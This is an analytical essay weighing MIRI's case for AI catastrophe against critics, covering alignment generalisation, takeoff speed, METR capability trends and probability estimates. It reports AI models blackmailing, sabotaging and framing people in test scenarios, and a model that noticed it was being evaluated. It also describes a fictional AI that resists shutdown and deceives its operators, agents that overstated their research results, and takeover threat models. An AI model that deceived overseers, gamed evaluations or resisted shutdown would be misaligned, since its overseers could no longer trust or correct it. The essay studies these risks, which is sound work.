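MIRI argues that an AI with an unintended goal would be harmful, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control. The AI could use the matter and energy in air, water, sunlight and human bodies for something else. It might also remove humans because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might kill them as a side effect, if its machinery multiplied so fast that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

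By some economists' reasoning, a superintelligence would keep humans as trading partners, since even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker party. MIRI answers that this fails once the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading, much as people didn't keep trading with horses after the car was invented.

MIRI concludes that most possible goals for an AI would be very bad for humans. It compares these goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, and warns that not knowing an AI's goal does not make the odds even. That is a fair point, but the number of possible goals does not determine the odds by itself, because they depend on which goals training tends to produce.

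Pope thinks that training draws from a small region of possible minds. Few learning methods work well, and the data come mostly from human text, so he expects AI minds to resemble human ones more than people assume. He cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, though the network had nearly 30 million. He takes this as a sign that trained networks differ from one another in fewer ways than their size suggests. He also observes that behaviour is easiest to instil when developers have many examples of it. Yudkowsky often asks how anyone could get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. The training data contain no examples of that, but they do contain many examples of people acting on human values.

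Harms doubts that resemblance is enough, because he regards human values as complex and fragile. AI systems also learn the flaws in their data. He argues that an AI trained on slaveholders' approval would have learned to defend slavery. *AGI Ruin* makes a similar point about the people who rate an AI's answers. Their mistakes are systematic, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the mistakes too.

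Neither side has shown much about what these systems would do with overwhelming power, which is the question that matters here. Pope's evidence is about how networks learn and represent things. It makes a randomly chosen alien goal look unlikely, but networks could still learn ambition and cruelty from human text. It is also not obvious that an AI with slightly wrong values belongs in the same category as one that would turn everyone into raw materials, and MIRI needs a stronger argument for this than the word "fragile".

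### The first critical try

Engineers usually fix a faulty design after it fails. Yudkowsky says practically all of the real danger from AI comes from losing the chance to do this. Researchers can learn from weaker systems whose failures are survivable, but once an AI is able to kill everyone, a bad enough error would leave no one to correct it.

MIRI also thinks that tests of weaker systems will be misleading. It compares them to deciding whether to give someone a great deal of power by seeing how they use power in a board game while they know they are being watched. An AI that has no realistic way to take over cannot show what it would do if it had one. An AI that has learned to deliberately look aligned would also hide its other problems.

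Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding AI systems that current methods don't meet. They can also study deliberate deception in advance. Deception could hide other problems, but Christiano doesn't think this changes the overall odds much, because if researchers fail to solve deception everyone dies, and if they succeed they can see and study the problems that remain.

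He also denies that present methods involve a great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones, because developers keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his list, where he argues that researchers would have to predict every later problem and bring it about early, in a form similar enough for the solution to carry over. How long a lesson from a weaker system stays useful depends heavily on how fast capabilities rise.

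Pope objects to Yudkowsky's frequent comparison of alignment with computer security. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. But Pope argues that a method that gave an AI good values 99 percent of the time would be close to a full solution, since nobody is searching for the remaining 1 percent of cases. He concedes that a bad enough failure would itself create an adversary. He is right that researchers don't need a defence against every possible superintelligence if they can avoid producing a hostile one, but this helps only if they can tell whether they have succeeded before they give the AI real power.

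MIRI can easily imagine alignment taking several generations of researchers. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because few people can tell a sound proposal from a plausible one and many have strong incentives to oversell their own. It cites OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team to align superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. Christiano shares some of this worry. He thinks the institutional problem is "vastly harder" because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so his pessimism is partly about the schedule.

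### What experiments on current models add

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about whether alignment training carries over to new situations. The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios where it could protect itself or advance a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of data, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

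| Additional training data | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well and gives its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

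The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though the user faced the dilemma in the conversations and the AI faced it in the test. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent.

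Training directly on scenarios like the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Good behaviour could also depend on superficial details. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

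Yudkowsky predicted the narrow results in 2022, when he wrote that training against bad behaviour in toy settings would produce local patches. The success of the advice conversations fits his views less well, because he had also written that nobody has a general way to get particular properties into a system, and here a small amount of training changed behaviour in a quite different kind of situation. It doesn't refute him, since he expected the patches to break inside a superintelligence and no model in the experiment was capable of a takeover. Both findings fit Christiano's view at least as well, since he expected researchers to find out by trial and error which methods work, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

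Seven months later, however, Jack Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice conversations therefore show that good behaviour can carry over, but not that it usually does. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to find out why a model behaves as it does.

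The result that most favours MIRI comes from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how the model appeared to be 0 percent misaligned but had recognised that it was being tested. MIRI had warned about this problem in its comparison with the board game, published months before the model came out. Anyone who took good test results as a direct measure of good values should have been surprised. On the other hand, Anthropic's interpretability researchers caught the problem in a model too weak to do much harm, which is the kind of early lesson that Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underrates.

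Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the optimists some support. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models, improving their scores on benchmarks for all ten kinds of alignment failure tested without making them less capable. Christiano had predicted that AI would help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for such complex work, and would add that a model's score can improve without any change in its underlying goals.

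People who have seen all this evidence still disagree about whether present systems are aligned. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he remains very worried about future ones. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned and that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He says he would not believe language models were aligned even if they passed every check.

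Discounting good results from today's models while taking alarming ones seriously can be consistent. If a weak AI with bad values would pass nearly every check, passing is poor evidence of good values, but a rare failure could still be strong evidence of a problem. Some people, however, discount good results because they think today's models are too unlike a superintelligence to provide much evidence about one, and that reason applies just as much to the alarming results.

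### How strong a probability the argument supports

Estimates of how hard alignment is differ widely. In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares assumed that AI capable of seizing power becomes feasible by 2070. He then gave a 95 percent chance that aligned versions would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that companies would still find attractive to deploy. The blogger whom Harms answered gave a 70 percent chance that ordinary training would be enough to align AI, and a 70 percent chance that better methods would succeed if it wasn't, which leaves a 9 percent chance that both fail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence team, said only that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe was between 10 and 90 percent. Christiano thinks we mostly don't know how hard the problem is.

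Harms himself doesn't claim that the public argument justifies his level of confidence. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. That experience is evidence, but outsiders have no good way to weigh it. Christiano's point about the corrigibility formula also applies here, since a small group's failure is weak evidence about what a large field could do.

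If someone builds superintelligence in the next decade with methods like today's, the argument without the private evidence supports a probability of very roughly 50 percent that an existential catastrophe follows at any later time. A careful person could defend anything from about 30 to 80 percent. A figure of 5 percent is hard to justify because developers cannot yet choose an AI's goals or reliably check them, and nobody has shown that good behaviour would survive a real opportunity to take over. But 95 percent would require that training almost never produces goals humans could live with, and that researchers almost never learn enough from weaker systems to fix the others. Going from even odds to 95 percent takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if alignment fails as if it succeeds. Humans would have invented contraception whether AI alignment fails or succeeds, and most of the results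 from current models are about as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's.

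## The argument from sharp gains in capability

MIRI researchers expect AI capabilities at some point to rise so sharply that developers will have little time to correct anything, and lessons from weaker systems will stop applying. This is their second argument, after the one about alignment. If they are right, developers who don't know which goals an AI has picked up can't rely on watching what it does, correcting it, and doing better with the next model. Much of the debate is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. Yudkowsky and Soares have given several reasons to expect a sharp rise, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

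### AI that improves AI

The oldest reason is recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an advanced enough machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result was far beyond human intelligence. After debating the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky tried to make it more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much intelligence an AI would gain by using what it has to improve itself. He suggested that each side of the debate write down a curve for these returns and say which assumptions it thinks history has ruled out. The relevant history includes human evolution, the growth of computing power and the improvement of chess programs.

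The simplest curve of this kind is:

Speed of improvement = k × (capability)^r

Here k is a constant and r describes the returns. If r is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, slows growth. Values of r just above and just below 1 produce nearly the same growth for a long time before they diverge widely, so past growth doesn't easily show whether r is above or below 1.

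MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because of this feedback loop and partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. MIRI also points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is better suited to rapid progress than most scientific work, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself without waiting for results from the outside world.

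Soares relies on self-improvement less than one might expect. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he didn't count on AI speeding up its own development before AGI, though he didn't rule it out. He mainly thought that self-improvement could make a dangerous AI more dangerous surprisingly quickly if developers lost control of it.

### Why most of a design may achieve little

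Soares's own reason to expect a sharp rise is that the results of thinking don't grow in proportion to its quality. He imagines an AI designing nanomachines, microscopic devices it could build from proteins. If the AI understands protein folding only well enough to complete 90 percent of the design, it doesn't get machines with 90 percent of the effect. He also thinks he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If the usefulness of thought changes this abruptly, developers might spend years taking AI from a rat's level to a monkey's in some domain, then pass the dangerous level in a weekend.

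Carlsmith replied that even technologies that seem all or nothing, such as flight, usually improve gradually. The first planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took a range of roughly 1,600 miles. Microsoft Word also got steadily better over many versions. Carlsmith thought being "almost" able to build nanotechnology would already let someone do impressive things. Soares agreed, but said it wouldn't let anyone "90%-save the world". Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought a model ten times the size of its predecessor might think far better.

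Both of them can be right, because ability can rise smoothly while one consequence of it appears suddenly. But everyone would be unprepared for the threshold only if little of importance happened just below it. Soares's concession counts against that. If AI that is nearly good enough to take over is also good enough to do a lot of cool things, many people will have such AI, and will have seen what it can do, before anyone has the dangerous kind. They might also use it to defend themselves.

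### The sharp left turn

Soares gave this family of arguments its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team's AI will at some point start to work very well far outside the situations it was trained on, mastering subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He also expects that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

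He illustrates it with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its researchers train an AI in video games and simulations to follow instructions, to let designated characters remove it from the game, and to avoid stripping the landscape for resources. They also find that it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, and conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities increase sharply. Its training not to dismiss bad news as unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept being switched off fails, and it begins to deceive its operators where that helps it.

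Soares compares good thinking to a well that minds slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, so a system that learns enough of them tends to learn the rest. But these skills serve almost any goal, and Soares argues that nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards human ones. He adds that the AI's incentive to avoid shutdown works against whatever its developers trained into it.

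A sharp gain in capability doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Soares observes that humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them, yet they outperform every other animal. With machines, they also broke sharply with earlier trends in measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. He lists some replies he has heard, such as that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, or that humans pulled ahead by inventing culture, which AI can't invent a second time, but he doesn't argue with them further in the essay. In his reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI development outright.

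One commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI would become relentless about its goals at about the same time as it became superhuman at science. Accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of goals might share a deep structure and still arrive decades apart. Similarly, someone before the industrial revolution could have argued that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon be creating enormous amounts of matter. They would have been wrong, because making even a small pile of matter takes a huge amount of energy.

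According to a comment in *Sharp left turn discourse*, optimists argue that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient will keep that motivation in a wide variety of situations, while pessimists ask whether it was robustly motivated to be obedient in the first place. If that is the real dispute, the sharp left turn argument depends heavily on MIRI's first argument, that training doesn't determine an AI's goals.

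Soares concedes that sceptics of his theory are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he expects little new warning. He doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could watching AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels. This makes the theory hard to refute and also hard to confirm. If nearly everything people observe beforehand is about equally likely whether or not the turn is coming, none of it should make anyone much more confident that it is.

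### Time, warnings and the one decisive try

A sharp rise in capability would make MIRI's point about the first critical try much stronger. If AI went from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks, researchers would have little chance to study systems similar to the one that matters. Carlsmith expects researchers to spend years working with systems capable enough to teach them about the real problem, while AI tools make that work easier. He thinks people will deploy AI in limited settings, see what goes wrong, and take back some of its powers. He finds it misleading to picture developers pressing a big red button once and crossing their fingers.

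Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning. Soares thinks few AI systems will ever be capable of a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being capable of killing everyone, so a disaster of that size is unlikely to come first. If it did, he expects people would not learn from it. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost around ten trillion dollars and which he predicted would not lead governments to end research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the result might be research bans and threats to bomb computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought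 events were unlikely to fall within so narrow a range.

The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 happened well before any AI could take over, so at least some bad behaviour appears early enough to serve as a warning. That doesn't mean the worst kinds will, and how much a slow takeoff would help depends on whether they do.

### What a slow takeoff would change

Christiano has long defended the main alternative to a sharp rise. By a slow takeoff he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, so life during a slow takeoff would not feel slow. He reasons that many companies are competing to build useful AI. Before any of them has a system that can transform the world, one of them will probably have a slightly worse system that is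 already enormously valuable. (His bet with Yudkowsky on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad came out of this disagreement.)

A small model shows what the extra time is worth. Suppose that the first attempt to align a powerful AI fails 90 percent of the time. Developers can test and repair the system in rounds of three months, and each round has a 30 percent chance of fixing a flaw that tests can reveal. Other flaws stay hidden until the AI is able to take over, either because it conceals them or because they concern opportunities it has never had. If h is the chance that a flaw is hidden and n is the number of rounds, then:

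P(failure) = 0.9 × [h + (1 − h) × 0.7ⁿ]

Soares told Carlsmith that AI's contribution to its own development might decide whether the "endgame", the last stage before the outcome is settled, lasts three months or three years. Each round in the model represents three months, so the endgame would last one round in the first case and twelve in the second.

| Chance that a flaw stays hidden | Failure after three months | Failure after three years |
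|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 10% |
| 50% | 77% | 46% |
| 90% | 87% | 81% |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Having three years instead of three months turns probable disaster into probable success if most flaws show up early, but it hardly matters if nearly all of them stay hidden.

Soares's position is close to the bottom row. He said that the difference between three months and three years matters much less to our chances than how well prepared people are when the endgame starts. Someone at MIRI who holds this view can therefore stop expecting a fast takeoff and still expect extinction, without contradiction. Soares also doubts that developers would use the time well. He imagines a team that catches its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear, which would hide the flaw without fixing it. Carlsmith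 thinks the head of a laboratory who saw such a plan would react much more strongly.

But Soares's pessimism still depends on researchers having little time. He told Carlsmith that he doesn't expect alignment to be "a feat of herculean difficulty", just too hard to finish in the time between the first team getting a capable enough AGI and somebody deploying one. In the 2022 essay he called it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", made harder because people would probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of having AGI. So his conclusion holds if takeoff lasts three years, but it might not if takeoff lasts thirty, or if researchers can already learn most of what they need from today's models.

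The two shared arguments therefore partly overlap. A fast takeoff matters most to someone who thinks researchers could find and fix most flaws if they had time. Anyone who already accepts MIRI's claim that tests of weak systems are misleading gains little further reason to expect catastrophe from a fast takeoff, so the second argument shouldn't count in full on top of the first.

### How quickly AI is improving

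The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

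The pace has increased since. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. He also observed that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles about every 110 days and reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate.

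The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But one plausible error in the human times would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Estimates for the newest models can be especially rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

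A straight line on METR's graph also needn't mean that AI is becoming more able at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which happened after the best models had passed that range.

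The larger doubt is whether the measure describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. For an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Even on that task, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

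### Whether AI can already improve itself

Recursive self-improvement in Good's sense requires an AI that can do the research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two leading models that had never seen the paper on that method. The group gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, with no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

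Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 percent of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after a correction for how much its own method slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated how novel and successful their results were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

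However, AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the company's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

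Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what such a doubling would require. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of around twelve. Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

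Her figures also show how strong the resistance is, since on her account a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work has only doubled the rate of progress. The loop will accelerate only if each new generation of AI speeds up research by more than the problems get harder, and one year of data from one company can't establish that. Those data do make recursive self-improvement much less speculative than it was when Yudkowsky wrote about returns on investment in 2013.

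### What a smooth but very fast trend means

So far AI has improved more as Christiano and Carlsmith expected than by a sudden jump. Carlsmith thought AI might become able to do short tasks well before it could do long ones, which is the pattern METR measures. Soares told him that really good programming or theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Models have since become very good at both, but still struggle to design a useful evaluation or invent a training method. Either full AGI is now very close, or abilities arrive more gradually than Soares supposed.

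The smooth trend is consistent with his threshold. A model's horizon could rise steadily from 27 hours to several months, and a takeover could become feasible somewhere along the way without any visible change in the graph. The trend does support Christiano's side in that researchers can learn from a series of gradually stronger systems, but those lessons may not apply to the first system capable of a takeover.

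The evidence on speed favors MIRI's side. Suppose researchers need six months to understand and fix a dangerous flaw. At the old doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks the best models can manage would grow by a factor of 1.8 while they worked. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 3.2. Soares also held that the endgame begins once AI contributes significantly to AI progress. By that test, it began some months ago if METR is right about Anthropic.

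The measurements suggest that AI will speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. If it sped up both equally, a short takeoff might contain as much corrective work as a long one. But AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can test whether a model would stay safe once it was able to take over. Epoch AI's agents exaggerated their results even on a task with a numerical score, so their claims about safety would need at least as much checking. This lag in alignment research is a better reason for pessimism than the sharp left turn, because it requires no sudden jump and people can already observe it. It also counts against the sharp left turn, since an AI that lags wherever its work is hard to grade is not yet generalising in the way Soares described.

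## How the arguments become a number above 90 percent

People who accept much the same premises about AI can put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 50 or 99 percent, because differences in confidence at each step of an argument compound. For example, Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and called it clear, extensive and well-reasoned. He agreed with its overall framing of the problem, but his own estimate was fifteen times as high as Carlsmith's.

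### Five percent and 77 percent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks like scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the same premises.

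| Premise (assuming the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
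| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Soares based his main estimate on a shorter, three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave an 85 percent chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, a 95 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build, and a 95 percent chance that the unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 77 percent. Carlsmith's figures for the same premises were 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again give about 5 percent.

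Their disagreement about timing explains little of this gap. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85 percent for the first premise and kept his other five numbers, he would get about 7 percent. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 65 percent, he would still get about 59 percent. Nearly all of the gap comes from what they expect to happen once such systems are feasible. Carlsmith's probabilities for his five later premises multiply to 8 percent, and Soares's probabilities for his two multiply to 90 percent. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that the first premise now looks close to a safe assumption. Treating it as certain would make those two figures their overall estimates, before adding the chance of any catastrophe that the premises leave out.

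No single later premise explains the gap either. On the six-step list, Soares gives a little over twice Carlsmith's probability both to safe systems being hard to build and to damage growing into a complete loss of power. Carlsmith's probabilities for the five later premises average 60 percent and multiply to about 8 percent. They would have to average 98 percent to multiply to 90 (both averages are geometric means). Carlsmith attributed the difference to giving significant weight to "no" on many premises where Soares was above 90 percent, "and this adds up".

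Carlsmith treated his numbers as uncertain. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Twelve reviewers of the report, including Soares, gave their own estimates. Half put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 2 percent or less. The last column of this selection shows each person's estimate assuming the systems are feasible by then.

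| Person | Feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070, if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Soares | 85% | Above 77% | Above 90% |

Wallace's total is lower than Carlsmith's only because he thought the systems much less likely to arrive by 2070. If they do arrive, he puts the chance of catastrophe about twice as high as Carlsmith does. Lifland gives the same chance of arrival by 2070 as Carlsmith, but his total is six times as high. Thorstad's total is so small because he put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at one in 1,000, and the chance of humans losing power at one in 200.

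Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. He was the only reviewer to cite deference to pessimists, and, like Soares, he also distrusted the method of multiplying probabilities.

### Why long chains give low numbers

Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* describes a way of making almost any event look unlikely. You list the stages that supposedly have to happen first, give each a probability, and multiply. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump would have to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2 percent. Trump got through the first four. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

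Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way make up to three mistakes. They don't update enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's method had produced his 5 percent estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each one about a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

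An invented example shows how much the failure to update can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI incompetently, and that each of five stages has a 95 percent chance of going wrong if it does and a 25 percent chance otherwise. Before anything happens, each stage looks 60 percent likely to go wrong, and multiplying those probabilities gives an 8 percent chance that all five do. But the first failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, so the second should then look 80 percent likely, the third 90 and the fifth 95, which makes the correct chance of all five failures 39 percent.

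The 60 matches the average of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his later premises, and the 8 matches their product. If he had completely missed a common cause this strong, correcting the mistake would raise his estimate for 2070 from 5 percent to about 25 percent, which is still only a third of Soares's estimate.

Carlsmith tried to avoid the problem. His probabilities were conditional on the earlier premises, and he told Soares he was thinking of raising the fifth because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world with a trillion dollars of damage. He also answered that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are and making any common cause a separate premise. He doubted that one cause linked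 all the premises here, since the ease of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

Jeff Kaufman made a similar defence of his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work, which Yudkowsky called an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman said his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

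Carlsmith got 5 percent from both the six-step and three-step versions of his argument, but their agreement shows little because he deliberately made them consistent. Soares's numbers are more informative. His estimate fell from 77 percent with three steps to 69 percent with six, even though he knew about the fallacy and had predicted the drop. The bias is therefore real, but in his case it lowered the estimate by eight points, whereas he and Carlsmith are 72 points apart on the three-step version.

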